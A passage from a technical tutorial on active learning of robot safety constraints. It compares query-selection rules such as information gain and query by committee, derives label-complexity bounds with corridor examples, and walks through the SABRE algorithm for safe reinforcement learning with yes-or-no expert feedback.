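| Expected information gain | 0.119 bits | 0.443 bits |

An agent that uses vote entropy, posterior disagreement or version-space halving asks X. An agent that uses expected information gain asks Y and can expect to learn nearly four times as much. Most of the uncertainty about the answer to X is about whether the expert will answer correctly, which reveals nothing about the constraint.

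Questions that split the remaining possibilities evenly are often hard to answer because they fall near the boundary between allowed and forbidden behavior. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car learning how fast its owner would like it to merge, somewhere between 20 and 30 mph. Asking whether the owner prefers 24.9 or 25.1 mph would halve the range, but hardly anyone could tell the difference. Bıyık and colleagues found that volume removal, then the leading way to choose such comparisons, did not produce easy questions. They replaced it with information gain and a model of how reliably people answer, which in principle required no more computation. In their studies with a robot arm, users preferred the new approach.

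Vote entropy can also go wrong because a vote discards each member's confidence. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan illustrate their rule with a machine that flips coins of different colors. A learner pays to see each flip and tries to predict whether each color is more likely to land heads or tails. The committee has four members, and their estimates of the chance of heads are enough to calculate the information gain from one more flip.

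| Coin | Members' estimates | Vote entropy | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 55%, 55%, 60%, 60% | 0 | 0.002 bits |
| Blue | 45%, 45%, 55%, 55% | 1 | 0.007 bits |
| Green | 48%, 75%, 85%, 95% | 0.81 | 0.123 bits |

The red coin shows why a committee helps. A single model would be very unsure of the next flip, but all four members agree that heads is more likely, so more flips would probably not change the prediction. Vote entropy correctly gives the red coin a score of zero. However, it ranks the blue coin above the green coin, even though a flip of the green coin is about 17 times as informative. The members disagree about which side the blue coin favors, but their estimates of the chance of heads are all so close to 50% that one flip would barely help show which estimate is right.

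Houlsby and colleagues saw the same weakness in an artificial test with a block of noisy points on the boundary between two classes. A committee that used votes did poorly there, and so did maximum entropy sampling, which scores questions only by the first term, H(answer).

The second term helps only if the agent has a reasonable estimate of the expert's error rate on each question. If the agent assumes the same rate for every question, it ranks them as vote entropy would. The error rate also determines how much the agent should update its posterior after each answer.

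### When information is not useful

An agent can gain a full bit from every question and still learn little of use. Freund and colleagues demonstrate this with a problem that amounts to two long corridors, each flooded from an unknown point onward. In either corridor, the agent gains one bit by asking whether the midpoint of the stretch where the flood might begin is flooded. Positions vary continuously, so it can keep halving that stretch indefinitely. If it always asks about the same corridor, it locates that flood ever more precisely, but its predictions about the other corridor never improve.

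The two-hypothesis filter avoids this problem because it draws states at random from both corridors. Once one corridor's disputed stretch is an eighth as long as the other's, eight out of nine questions will be about the longer stretch.

*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) makes a more general version of this criticism. BALD reduces uncertainty about a model's parameters, regardless of which inputs the model will have to make predictions about. For a robot, those inputs are the states it is likely to visit. Scores based on the agent's plan go further by counting only information that could change what the agent does.

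### Scores from a small sample

The calculations so far use the exact posterior, but in practice the agent usually estimates *p* from a sample, and small samples give misleading scores. Suppose a committee has five members drawn at random from the posterior. For a state with *p* = 50%, the best possible question, there is a 6% chance that all five will vote the same way, which gives a score of zero. For a cell in Family A, the chance is 51%, and the committee would need 35 members to reduce it below 1%.

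Five votes also allow only three scores: 0, 0.72 and 0.97. Hundreds of states may tie for the top score, including many whose true *p* is far from 50%. The scores are also too low on average. For a state with *p* = 50%, a committee of five gives a mean vote entropy of 0.83 instead of 1.

A poor approximation to the posterior can harm the choice of question more than a rough calculation of the score. Houlsby and colleagues tested this on a cancer dataset by comparing the questions chosen with each shortcut to the best question according to extensive sampling. Their formula for the average entropy lost about 0.2% of the available information. Expectation propagation, an iterative way of fitting a bell curve to the posterior, lost about 7.5%. The cruder Laplace approximation, which fits the curve around the posterior's peak, lost about 42%.

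For a large neural network, even an approximate posterior over all the parameters may take too much computation. *BALD-SAM* (2026) uses information gain to choose where a person should next guide SAM, an image-segmentation model with hundreds of millions of parameters. To make the calculation feasible, the method freezes SAM, adds a small network, and calculates uncertainty only for the added network's last layer. All the hypotheses therefore share any error in the frozen network, and the method must still recalculate every score after each interaction.

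### Asking several questions at once

The agent has to choose a batch of questions if the expert prefers to answer several in one sitting, or if retraining the committee after each answer takes too long. According to *BatchBALD* (2019), the usual practice is to score each question separately and take those with the highest scores. This tends to select near-duplicates, because if one state is highly disputed, its neighbors usually are too.

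In Family B, the two highest-scoring cells are cell 4 and one of its neighbors. Their scores add up to 1.95 bits, but this total counts much of the information twice. For example, if cell 4 is forbidden, cell 5 must be too. Together, the answers about cells 4 and 5 yield only 1.41 bits.

*BatchBALD* therefore scores the batch as a whole. *ConBatch-BAL* (2025), which applies the method when labels have a limited budget, gives the score as the joint entropy of all the answers minus the average entropy that would remain if the hypothesis were known:

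H(all answers) − average of H(all answers given hypothesis)

With an expert who never errs, the second term is again zero. One of the best pairs in the corridor is cells 3 and 6, which divides the eight hypotheses into groups of three, three and two and yields 1.56 bits. None of the best pairs contains cell 4, even though cell 4 is the best single question. A program that builds its batch one question at a time would start with cell 4, add cell 2 or 6, and get 1.5 bits.

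The number of possible batches grows very quickly, so some programs use a rule that takes less computation. In *An Active Learning Framework for Constructing High-fidelity Mobility Maps*, Marple, Gorsich and colleagues (2020) wanted to predict how fast a military vehicle could cross different kinds of terrain. A physics simulation served as the expert, and it could take over a week on 20 processor cores, so they had to run several at once. They restricted the batch to points where no more than half of the committee agreed on an answer, then chose points far from each other and from those already labeled. Distance is a reasonable guide if nearby states tend to have the same answer. It wouldn't help in Family A, where learning that one cell is allowed doesn't make its neighbor any more likely to be allowed than a cell at the far end.

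Asking questions in a batch yields less information than asking them one at a time, even when the agent chooses the batch well. If the agent hears the answer about cell 4 before choosing its next question, it can split the remaining four hypotheses evenly and gain 2 bits from the two questions. The best pair chosen in advance yields 0.44 bits less.

### Looking only one step ahead

All these rules are greedy, meaning the agent chooses the best next question without planning later ones. An even split now may leave a group of hypotheses that no later question can split well, when a slightly less even split would have led to better questions.

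Planning the whole sequence of questions is usually impractical. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) notes that finding the best sequence is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Houlsby and colleagues cite mathematical results showing that greedy choice can come close to the best plan. In Family B, greedy choice is the best plan because each question can split the remaining hypotheses evenly until one is left.

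### Comparisons with random questions

The most recent comparison on constraints is by Qiu and colleagues. Their program requests demonstrations that should pass close to the places where its estimate of the constraint is most uncertain. In simulations of a wheeled vehicle and a quadcopter, and in experiments with a real robot arm, it inferred constraints more accurately than a version that chose start and goal points at random. On the arm, it made fewer false-safe and fewer false-forbidden errors. These results are encouraging for active constraint learning, although the program scores demonstrations by the variance of a Gaussian process and not by any of the rules above.

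Marple and colleagues report that their method trained a neural network to higher accuracy than random sampling did, using less than half as many simulations. They put the cost of even 200 labeled points at over ten thousand dollars, so the saving matters. But their tests had only two or three input variables, and a constraint may depend on many more.

Houlsby and colleagues compared more of the rules, testing BALD against eight alternatives, including random questions, on artificial problems and standard datasets. BALD did significantly better than random choice and was among the best methods on every dataset. Maximum entropy sampling and committees that used votes usually came close, and maximum entropy sampling did as well as BALD on many of the real datasets. Houlsby and colleagues conclude that those datasets contained little noise, which fits the equivalence result.

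Large committees may not be necessary. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan taught a program to label each word in English sentences as a noun, verb or other part of speech. Every committee method they tried greatly reduced the number of labels needed, and a committee of two, which had no settings to tune, gave excellent results.

Random questions can do about as well as chosen ones at the beginning, when most of the map is still in dispute. With all eight flood hypotheses remaining, a question about a random cell in the corridor yields 0.70 bits on average, compared with 1 bit for cell 4. When only two hypotheses are left, they disagree about just one cell. Asking about that cell still yields 1 bit, but a random question yields 0.125 bits on average.

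Seung and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a perceptron, a very simple neural network. When a two-member committee chose the questions, the error stayed very close to the error with random questions until there were roughly as many answers as weights in the network. After that, the error fell much faster with the committee's questions.

Choosing at random also does as well as the scoring rules when all the disputed states have the same score. In Family A, an agent that asks about any unchecked cell does as well as one that calculates information gain. Freund and colleagues cite a broader negative result, a 1990 proof by Eisenberg and Rivest that, for a natural group of learning problems, choosing which points to ask about does not greatly reduce the number of labels needed in the worst case. The learner can do better on some of those problems if it also sees plenty of random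 unlabeled examples, as the two-hypothesis filter does.

Scoring can even hurt performance at first. Houlsby and colleagues saw BALD occasionally do poorly on its first few questions, possibly because a model fitted to so little data picked unusual points. They suggest choosing those questions at random.

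## How many questions are needed

Label complexity is the number of expert answers an agent needs to reach a stated accuracy with a stated probability, where each answer labels a state as allowed or forbidden. It depends less on the number of constraint hypotheses than on how they are arranged. With 1,000 hypotheses, an agent may need ten questions or several hundred. The counts in this section assume the expert is always right, and wrong answers raise them.

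### The lower bound

A yes-or-no question has two possible answers, so *q* questions can produce at most 2^*q* different sequences of answers. If two hypotheses would lead to the same sequence, the agent can't tell which of them is true. To identify one hypothesis out of *N*, it therefore needs 2^*q* ≥ *N*, which means

*q* ≥ log₂ *N*.

Distinguishing the eight hypotheses about the corridor takes at least three questions in the worst case, and also at least three on average if the hypotheses are equally likely.

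The agent can reach this bound in Family B, where the corridor is flooded from an unknown cell onward. It asks about cell 4, then about cell 2 or 6, and the third answer shows where the flood starts.

In Family A, where exactly one cell has a hole, it cannot. The answer "forbidden" ends the search, but the answer "allowed" removes only one hypothesis. An agent that checks the cells in order needs one question if the hole is in cell 1, two if it is in cell 2, and so on up to seven for cell 7. Seven questions are also enough for cell 8, because the hole must be there if the other cells are safe. The average is

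(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 + 7) / 8 = 4.375.

No other order of questions does better, because the hole is equally likely to be in any cell. To need fewer questions, the agent would have to ask a different kind. Asking about whole trajectories can reduce the number needed for Family A to three.

The gap widens as the corridor gets longer. With 1,000 cells, the agent can locate the start of a flood with ten questions, but finding a single hole can take 999 and takes 500.5 on average.

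Prior knowledge lowers the average number of questions but not the worst case. Suppose the designer has good reason to assign a probability of 93% to the hole being in cell 5 and 1% to each other cell. The lower bound on the average is then the entropy of this prior, 0.56 bits. An agent that starts with cell 5 needs 1.27 questions on average but may still need seven.

An agent can also come close to the lower bound without saving the expert any work. If any of the 255 markings that block the corridor could be the correct one, the bound is 7.99 questions. Without any theory, the agent would ask about all eight cells, which nearly matches the bound.

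### The disagreement coefficient

The lower bound counts hypotheses but ignores how they overlap. The disagreement coefficient, written θ, measures how fast the region of disagreement shrinks as the remaining hypotheses get closer to the truth. Steve Hanneke introduced it to active learning in 2007. Wiener, Hanneke and El-Yaniv (2014), in *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning*, give a definition that amounts to four steps:

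1. Choose a fraction *r*, and collect every hypothesis that differs from the true constraint on at most that fraction of states.
2. Find the fraction of states on which at least two of the collected hypotheses disagree.
3. Divide this fraction by *r*.
4. Repeat for every *r* down to the smallest error of interest. The coefficient is the largest ratio, or 1 if no ratio is larger than 1.

The fractions give more weight to states that the agent meets more often. For the corridor, we give every cell the same weight.

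In Family A with *n* cells, any two hypotheses differ on exactly two cells, the hole in one and the hole in the other. At *r* = 2/*n*, the collection therefore includes the whole family, and its hypotheses do not all agree on any cell. The ratio is 1 divided by 2/*n*, so θ = *n*/2, which is 4 for the eight-cell corridor and 500 for one with 1,000 cells.

In Family B, a hypothesis that misplaces the start of the flood by *j* cells is wrong about *j* cells. The hypotheses that misplace it by at most *j* cells disagree about 2*j* cells in total, so the ratio is 2 for a corridor of any length. The ratio is smaller if the flood starts near one end.

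If every remaining flood hypothesis is within 1% of the truth, the safety of at most 2% of the corridor is still uncertain. If the hazard is instead a single hole somewhere in 1,000 cells, every hypothesis is within 0.2% of the truth before the agent asks anything, yet any cell could be the hole.

This example also shows a danger in measuring accuracy as a share of states. An agent that guesses where the hole is, without asking any questions, will be right about at least 99.8% of the cells. If it guesses wrong, one of its two errors is marking the hole as safe. A bound on the number of questions needed for 99% accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent will find a small hazard.

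Many constraints resemble the flood more than the hole. Wiener and colleagues cite a result for states spread evenly over a sphere in *k* dimensions, with a flat boundary through the center. In that case, the coefficient is within a factor of 4 of π√*k* or 1/*r*, whichever is smaller, where *r* is the smallest error of interest. Since π√*k* is about 6 for four dimensions and 31 for a hundred, extra features raise the coefficient fairly slowly.

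### Asking about every disputed state

The simplest algorithm with a bound based on θ is CAL, which takes its name from Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, who published it in 1994. It works as follows:

1. Draw a state at random.
2. If all the remaining hypotheses agree about the state, move on without asking.
3. If any two disagree, ask the expert and remove the hypotheses that the answer contradicts.
4. Repeat until the budget of questions runs out, then return any remaining hypothesis.

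CAL asks the expert about each state it draws unless it can already infer the answer, so it ends up with the same version space as if the expert had labeled every one. It doesn't search for the best question to ask.

The bound on its questions also involves the VC dimension *d*, which measures how flexible a set of hypotheses is. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (Hanneke, 2015) defines it as the size of the largest group of states that the hypotheses can mark in every possible way. Both corridor families have a VC dimension of 1, because no hypothesis in Family A forbids two cells at once and none in Family B forbids a cell and allows a later one. For the 255 unrestricted markings, *d* is 7.

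Leaving out constants and smaller logarithmic factors, the argument for the bound is short. After CAL has drawn *m* random states, every remaining hypothesis has an error of at most about *d*/*m*. By the definition of θ, these hypotheses disagree about a fraction of at most θ*d*/*m* of the states, which is also the chance that the next state requires a question. Adding up these chances gives

θ*d* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*m*) ≈ θ*d* × ln *m*.

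To bring the error down to ε, CAL must draw about *d*/ε states, so the number of questions is roughly

θ × *d* × log(1/ε).

An agent that asked about every state it drew would need about *d*/ε answers. For an error of 0.1% with *d* = 1, that is 1,000 answers, whereas the formula for CAL gives about 14 in the flooded corridor. With a hole in a 1,000-cell corridor, the formula gives about 3,450. This is more than the number of cells, so the formula does not guarantee any saving there.

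These formulas show how the number of questions grows, but a designer shouldn't use them to set a budget. Wiener and colleagues prove an upper limit with all its constants, based on the smallest set of answers that would produce the same version space. For the flood, that set has at most two answers, those for the last allowed cell and the first forbidden one. Even so, the limit for 1,000 random states at 95% confidence is nearly 9,700 questions, although CAL can't ask more than 1,000. The average for a flood in a 1,000-cell corridor is 13 questions.

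With a different algorithm, the estimate can use the number of hypotheses, *N*, instead of the VC dimension. The algorithm in *Efficient and Parsimonious Agnostic Active Learning* (Huang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2015) asks about a disputed state with a probability calculated to minimize the number of questions. If the expert is always right, it needs roughly θ × log(*N*/δ) questions, again ignoring smaller factors, where δ is the accepted chance of failure.

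All these bounds assume the agent can ask about any state it draws. The label bound for SABRE, an algorithm in the next section, covers an agent that must reach a state before asking about it.

### The bound for query by committee

The two-hypothesis filter from the previous section asks fewer questions than CAL, because it tends to skip states on which only a few hypotheses dissent. In their 1997 paper, Freund and colleagues proved that the number of questions grows roughly as

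(*d*/*g*) × log(1/ε),

where *g* is the least information, in bits, that a question passing the filter yields on average at any stage of learning. The theorem has several conditions:

- The expert never errs, and the VC dimension is finite.
- Nature draws the true constraint from the same prior that the agent uses.
- States arrive at random, and the agent can draw hypotheses at random from its exact posterior.
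- *g* stays above zero however much the agent has already learned.

The last condition is the hardest to check. It holds for the flood, where a question that passes the filter yields at least about 0.84 bits on average, however long the corridor is. For a single hole in 1,000 cells, the first question yields only 0.011 bits, and this falls toward zero as the corridor gets longer. Freund and colleagues showed that the condition holds for perceptrons, which separate points with a flat boundary, when the points and the prior are spread nearly evenly.

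The table compares the average number of questions needed to identify the constraint when all the hypotheses are equally likely.

| Method | Flood, 8 cells | Flood, 1,000 cells | Hole, 8 cells | Hole, 1,000 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best split every time | 3 | 9.98 | 4.375 | 500.5 |
| Two-hypothesis filter | 3.33 | 11.6 | 4.375 | 500.5 |
| CAL | 3.44 | 13.0 | 4.375 | 500.5 |

CAL needs only three more questions than the best method to find the flood in the long corridor. Assuming that the hazard is a flood instead of a hole reduces the number of questions by almost 490. A designer will therefore often gain more from a justified assumption about the hazard than from a better way of choosing questions.

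### Greedy halving and the best possible plan

The bounds so far apply to random streams of states. If the agent can choose any question, it can use greedy halving, also called generalized binary search, and always ask the question that splits the remaining probability most evenly. The natural benchmark is the best possible plan, a decision tree that specifies the next question after every sequence of answers.

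Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, explain why greedy halving can't do too badly. They call a problem adaptive submodular if the expected benefit of a question never rises as other answers come in, which is a form of diminishing returns. Here the benefit is the probability mass that the answer removes from the version space, which is proportional to the number of hypotheses removed if they are all equally likely.

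Suppose *a* of the remaining hypotheses forbid a state and *b* allow it. The answer "forbidden" has a probability of *a*/(*a* + *b*) and removes *b* hypotheses. The answer "allowed" has a probability of *b*/(*a* + *b*) and removes *a*. The expected number removed is therefore

2*ab* / (*a* + *b*),

which can only fall or stay the same as *a* and *b* shrink. In Family B, a question about cell 2 initially removes three hypotheses on average. Once the agent knows that cell 4 is forbidden, the same question removes only two. Its information gain goes the other way, from 0.811 bits to 1 bit, so the guarantee depends on counting eliminated hypotheses and not bits.

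Roughly speaking, diminishing returns limit how much the agent can lose by being greedy, which means always asking the question that removes the most wrong hypotheses now. If the best plan could remove all the remaining wrong hypotheses with about *k* more questions, at least one of those questions must remove about 1/*k* of them. Because returns diminish, that question would remove at least as many if the agent asked it now. The greedy question removes at least as many as that one, so each step removes at least about 1/*k* of the remaining wrong hypotheses, and an agent that starts with *N* of them finishes after about *k* × ln *N* questions.

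Turning this sketch into a proof for average costs was harder than it looked. Golovin and Krause originally claimed that the greedy rule costs at most one plus a logarithm times as much as the best plan. Nan and Saligrama pointed out a flaw in the proof in 2017, and the corrected theorem squares that factor:

average questions ≤ best possible average × (ln(1/*p*_min) + 1)²

Here *p*_min is the prior probability of the least likely hypothesis. For 1,000 equally likely hypotheses, the factor is about 63.

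Even the squared version fails when questions have different costs. Harris and Nagarajan (2024), in *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover*, built a counterexample with four tests, where the aim is to get one success at the lowest total cost. Four hidden coins each come up heads with the same probability. Test *a* succeeds if coin 1 or 2 is heads, test *b* if coin 3 or 4 is, and test *c* if coin 1 or 3 is. A fourth test always succeeds but costs more. Tests *a*, *b* and *c* look equally good at first, so a greedy program may start with *c*, even though *a* and *b* together check all four coins and *c* only rechecks two of them.

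In this example, the greedy rule can cost 15% more than the best plan, although the squared formula implies it should be optimal. A computer search found another case where it costs 30% more. These counterexamples involve unequal costs, so they don't refute the theorem for questions that all cost the same.

### Newer and sharper guarantees

Al-Thani, Cui and Nagarajan (2022), in *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover*, removed the square from the earlier bound. They proved that the greedy rule costs at most 4(1 + ln(*Q*/η)) times as much as the best plan, where *Q* is the total benefit the agent needs and η is the smallest shortfall it can have before reaching *Q*. For *N* equally likely hypotheses, *Q*/η is *N* − 1. The result also holds when questions have different costs.

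The guarantee can still be poor if the prior is very uneven. In the squared formula, a single hypothesis with a probability of one in a billion raises the factor to about 470. Golovin and Krause suggest raising such tiny probabilities before running the program. *A Simple Approximation Algorithm for Optimal Decision Tree* (Zhuo and Nagarajan, 2025) instead changes the greedy rule to pick the question that eliminates the largest expected number of hypotheses per unit of cost. This rule uses the prior to predict the answer but counts every eliminated hypothesis equally. Its factor is 8(1 + ln *N*) for any prior, costs and number of possible answers.

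*Simpler Logarithmic Approximation Algorithms for the Optimal Decision Tree* (Szyfelbein, 2026) gives an algorithm that chooses questions in groups. It searches for a group that takes little effort to ask and whose answers, whatever they are, would together leave only a limited share of the hypotheses. It asks these questions one by one until enough hypotheses are gone, then forms a new group. If each group halves the possibilities in Family A, the agent asks up to four questions, then two, then one, which again makes seven. The same plan limits both the worst-case and the average number of questions.

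| Guarantee | Factor | Value for *N* = 1,000, equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Golovin and Krause, corrected | (ln(1/*p*_min) + 1)² | 63 |
| Al-Thani and colleagues | 4(1 + ln(*N* − 1)) | 32 |
| Zhuo and Nagarajan | 8(1 + ln *N*) | 63 |
| Szyfelbein, average | 7.3 log₂ *N* | 73 |
| Szyfelbein, worst case | 3.65 log₂ *N* | 36 |

The two latest results are more general or simpler to prove, but their factors are not the smallest. For equally likely hypotheses and yes-or-no questions, as in the corridor, Zhuo and Nagarajan list an earlier bound of ln *N*, or 6.9 for 1,000 hypotheses. None of the factors in the table is useful for the eight-cell corridor, because the agent never needs more than seven questions there and no plan can average fewer than three.

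In practice, the greedy rule usually does much better than its guarantee. When Al-Thani and colleagues tested it on real identification problems, its cost was close to a lower bound on the cost of any plan.

The guarantee is also tighter when even the best plan needs many questions. *A Tight Analysis of Greedy Yields Subexponential Time Approximation* (2019) proves that, for equally likely hypotheses, the factor is proportional to log *N* divided by the logarithm of the average number of questions the best plan asks. For a single hole, the best plan asks about *N*/2 questions, so this ratio is close to 1. The agent is then close to the best plan, but it often still has to check most of the corridor.

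### A bound for inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations. Melo and Lopes adapted greedy halving to this problem in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2013). To their knowledge, theirs was the first active method in the field with a proven bound on the number of questions. The agent starts with a finite set of possible reward functions and works out the best action in each state under each one. It then asks the expert for the right action in a state where the weighted predictions are most divided, or in a state from one of two neighboring groups whose confident predictions differ from each other.

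After *t* answers, the probability that the agent's leading hypothesis is wrong is at most

|*H*| × (1 − λ)^*t*,

where |*H*| is the number of hypotheses. The number λ depends on how informative the available questions are and how reliable the agent assumes the expert to be. To bring the chance of error below δ, it is therefore enough to ask

*t* ≥ ln(|*H*|/δ) / λ

questions. The largest possible λ is just under 1/4. With a value that high, the first formula gives about 18 questions for eight hypotheses and a 5% chance of error, and about 35 for 1,000 hypotheses. These figures are several times the lower bounds of 3 and 10, but they grow just as slowly.

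The theorem requires every hypothesis to pick a single best action in each state. The agent must also assume an error rate above the expert's true one, so it can't treat the expert's answers as certain even if they are. The strictest condition is that the agent must be able to get from any group of states to any other through a chain of groups in which only one hypothesis treats each consecutive pair differently.

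The argument also applies to other classification problems, so we can replace the actions with the answers "allowed" and "forbidden" and check this condition on the corridor. Family B meets the condition, because the only hypothesis that separates cells 4 and 5 is the one in which the flood starts at cell 5. Family A does not, because two hypotheses separate any pair of cells, one for a hole in each cell.

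### Cases that defeat every strategy

A single hole defeats every way of choosing single-cell questions, because the expert may keep answering "allowed" whatever order the agent uses.

Hanneke describes a measure of this difficulty called the star number. It is the size of the largest group of states where, for some hypothesis, each state has a rival hypothesis that disagrees with the first about that state and no other in the group. If the first hypothesis is true and the agent can ask only about states in the group, it must ask about all of them to rule out every rival. The star number is *n* − 1 for a hole in one of *n* cells but only 2 for a flood.

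According to Hanneke, the star number is also the largest value the disagreement coefficient can take under any distribution of states. For example, if the robot spends all its time in cells 1 to 7 and the hole is in cell 8, the coefficient is 7 instead of 4.

Choosing questions carefully can also offer only a negligible improvement if the designer assumes nothing about how states are related. Melo and Lopes observe that when every possible policy is a hypothesis, an answer about one state gives no information about any other, so the agent has to sample all the states sufficiently.

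Computing power also limits how well the questions can be planned. Zhuo and Nagarajan cite a proof that, for general priors, finding a plan guaranteed to be within a factor of less than ln *N* of the best is NP-hard. The problem may be easier when the hypotheses are equally likely and the questions are yes-or-no. Szyfelbein notes that the hardness result does not cover this case.

The designer can often avoid the worst case by assuming a minimum size for the hazard. Suppose a corridor of 1,000 cells contains one flooded patch at least 100 cells long. The agent can ask about cells 100, 200 and so on up to 900. Either one of these cells is forbidden or the patch must include cell 1,000. The agent can then find both edges by repeated halving, using at most 23 questions in total. But if the patch is only ten cells long, all nine of the first questions may miss it, and the agent will wrongly conclude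 that the patch is at the far end.

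## Asking about states the agent must first reach

The question counts so far assume that the agent can ask about any state, which is possible if it and the expert share a map. But if the agent can describe a state only by showing what its camera recorded there, the expert can judge only states that the agent has observed. To ask about a disputed state it has not yet observed, the agent must first reach that state without breaking the constraint on the way.

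### How travel changes the number of questions

With a map, the robot can locate the start of a flood in the eight-cell corridor (Family B) with three questions, the first about cell 4. Suppose instead that the robot must stand next to a cell and photograph it before the expert can say whether the robot may enter. From the start square, it can ask only about cell 1. If the expert allows that, the robot can drive into cell 1 and ask about cell 2. Locating a flood that starts at cell 5 takes five questions, and the average over the eight hypotheses is 4.375, the same as for a single hole. In a corridor of 1,000 cells, having to photograph each cell first raises the average from about 10 questions to 500.5.

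Halving no longer works because it requires a jump into the middle of the disputed area, where the robot can't safely go.

The bound for CAL, the algorithm that asks about every disputed state it draws, assumes that states keep arriving from the same distribution. This assumption fails when the agent has to travel to states and learns from each answer, because its policy keeps changing and each new policy takes it to different states. The agent may have settled nearly every dispute along its old routes and still find many along the new ones.

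### The setting for SABRE

*Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2023) presents an algorithm called SABRE for these conditions. The paper's example is a robot that learns to vacuum a house without rolling down the stairs, driving over electrical cords or sucking up the owner's possessions. The robot uses reinforcement learning, improving its policy by trial and error over a series of episodes. Each episode has a fixed number of steps, *H*, called the horizon.

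The owner does not supervise the robot while it works. Between episodes, the robot can show the owner situations it has observed and ask whether a particular action would be safe there. It doesn't have to try the action first, so it can stop at the top of the stairs and later ask about moving forward.

The robot must not take any unsafe action, even while learning, so when in doubt it needs an option that is always safe, such as staying still, ending the episode or handing control to a person.

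The owner answers only yes or no, whereas many earlier methods assume that the agent receives a number measuring how safe an action is. Numbers make it easier to predict whether states the agent has not yet reached are safe. If the water is 1 cm deep in one cell, 2 cm in the next and 3 cm in the one after, a robot can estimate where it will become too deep, but it could not tell how close that limit is from three answers of "allowed".

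### SABRE line by line

SABRE keeps an exact version space of hypotheses about state-action pairs. A state is disputed if the remaining hypotheses disagree about at least one action there. A policy is known to be safe if every remaining hypothesis allows all its actions. The agent's fallback, such as staying still, is always known to be safe.

The numbers below match the lines of the published algorithm.

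1. Start an epoch. There are *N* epochs in total.
2. Work out which policies are known to be safe, and use only these until the epoch ends.
3. Carry over all the answers collected so far.
4. Start a round of exploration. There are *B* rounds in each epoch.
5. Define a temporary reward of 1 for each step in a disputed state and 0 for any other step, ignoring the reward for the real task.
6. Run an ordinary reinforcement learning program to find a permitted policy that earns as much of the temporary reward as possible.
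7. Follow that policy for *m* episodes and record every state the agent observes.
8. Ask the expert about each disputed action in those states, and remove the hypotheses that the answers contradict.
9. After the last epoch, find the policy that earns the most reward on the real task among those now known to be safe.

The agent acts in the real environment while it learns the exploring policy in line 6, so it needs protection during that step too. Bennett and colleagues suggest placing a filter between the learning program and the robot. Whenever the program proposes an action that is not known to be safe, the filter replaces it with the fallback.

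If the safety rule is linear, the program can check whether an action is disputed by solving two linear programs, as in the warehouse example. More flexible rules can make this check useless. Some kernel methods, which can draw almost any boundary, can fit every possible labeling of new points, so every unlabeled state stays disputed. The designer can avoid this by assuming a minimum gap between safe and unsafe states.

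In the flooded corridor, the start square is a disputed state in the first epoch because it is unclear whether the robot is allowed to move forward. The robot observes the square, and the expert allows the move. In the second epoch, the robot can enter cell 1, where the next action is disputed. If the flood starts at cell 5, the expert ends the dispute in the fifth epoch by forbidding the move out of cell 4.

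### Why the agent ignores its task at first

A simpler agent would pursue the real task from the beginning, switch to its fallback whenever it reached a disputed state, and ask about that state after the episode. It would be just as safe, but Bennett and colleagues argue that it might learn slowly, because it would resolve disputes only about states it happened to reach while seeking reward.

They show what unresolved disputes can cost. Let *U* be the highest probability, over all truly safe policies, of meeting at least one disputed state in an episode. Then

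shortfall against all safe policies ≤ shortfall against policies known to be safe + *H* × *U*.

To see why, we can change the best truly safe policy so that it switches to the fallback as soon as it reaches a disputed state. Every remaining hypothesis allows the changed policy, so the agent could already use it. It earns less only in episodes that include a disputed state, and loses at most *H* in each, since no step is worth more than 1. With a horizon of 5 and a *U* of 2%, the average loss is at most 0.1 per episode.

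This also shows which ambiguities the agent can leave unresolved. Suppose any marking of the corridor is possible, and the expert has forbidden cells 5 and 7. Cell 6 may or may not be safe, but the robot can't reach it from either end without entering a forbidden cell. Cell 6 therefore adds nothing to *U*, and the robot loses no reward by never learning whether it is safe.

### Why there are two loops

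Each round of the inner loop (lines 4 to 8) deals with the disputed states that one policy encounters. If the agent follows that policy for enough episodes, the expert's answers will very probably at least halve the share of time it spends in disputed states, unless that share was already negligible. Another permitted policy may still encounter many disputed states, so the next round trains a new policy to look for those the last one missed. The search can't go on for long if a few policies can together cover every state that permitted policies reach.

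The inner loop can't take the agent beyond the limits set at the start of the epoch, however many rounds it runs. A robot that isn't permitted to enter cell 1 will never see the way into cell 2. The outer loop updates the set of permitted policies, which lets the agent travel further. Bennett and colleagues prove that after *n* epochs the agent rarely meets a disputed state in the first *n* steps of any safe policy. Covering a whole episode of *H* steps therefore takes *H* epochs.

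The agent waits until the next epoch to use new permissions because the proof measures progress over a fixed set of states. If that set grew after every round, new disputes could appear while the agent was still settling the old ones. Bennett and colleagues think a better analysis might show that a single loop is enough.

### Four assumptions and two bounds

The main theorem rests on four assumptions:

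- **A reliable learner.** For any reward and any set of permitted policies, the reinforcement learning program very probably finds a nearly optimal policy in a reasonable number of episodes, without ever leaving the permitted set.
- **A correct hypothesis class and a fallback.** The true constraint is one of the hypotheses, and the agent knows at least one safe policy.
- **A limited territory.** For any set of safe policies, there are at most *d*_Π policies in the set that together visit every group of states at least as often as any single policy in the set. In an MDP with a finite number of states, *d*_Π is at most that number.
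- **A bounded disagreement coefficient.** At every step of every safe policy, the coefficient from the previous section is at most *d*_θ.

SABRE's safety guarantee requires only that the true constraint is in the hypothesis class and that the expert answers correctly. Under these two assumptions, SABRE is certain, not just highly likely, to avoid every unsafe action. If the true constraint is missing from the class, a policy that every hypothesis allows may still be unsafe.

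All four assumptions are necessary for the bounds on effort. Suppose we want a policy whose average reward per episode is within ε of the best safe policy's, with a probability of failure of at most δ. If *A* is the number of actions, *d* is the VC dimension of the hypotheses, and we ignore constants and smaller factors, the number of answers grows as

*A* × *H*² × log(1/ε) × log(1/δ) × *d*_Π × *d*_θ² × *d*.

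The number of episodes grows as

*H*⁴/ε × log(1/δ) × *d*_Π × *d*_θ² × *d*,

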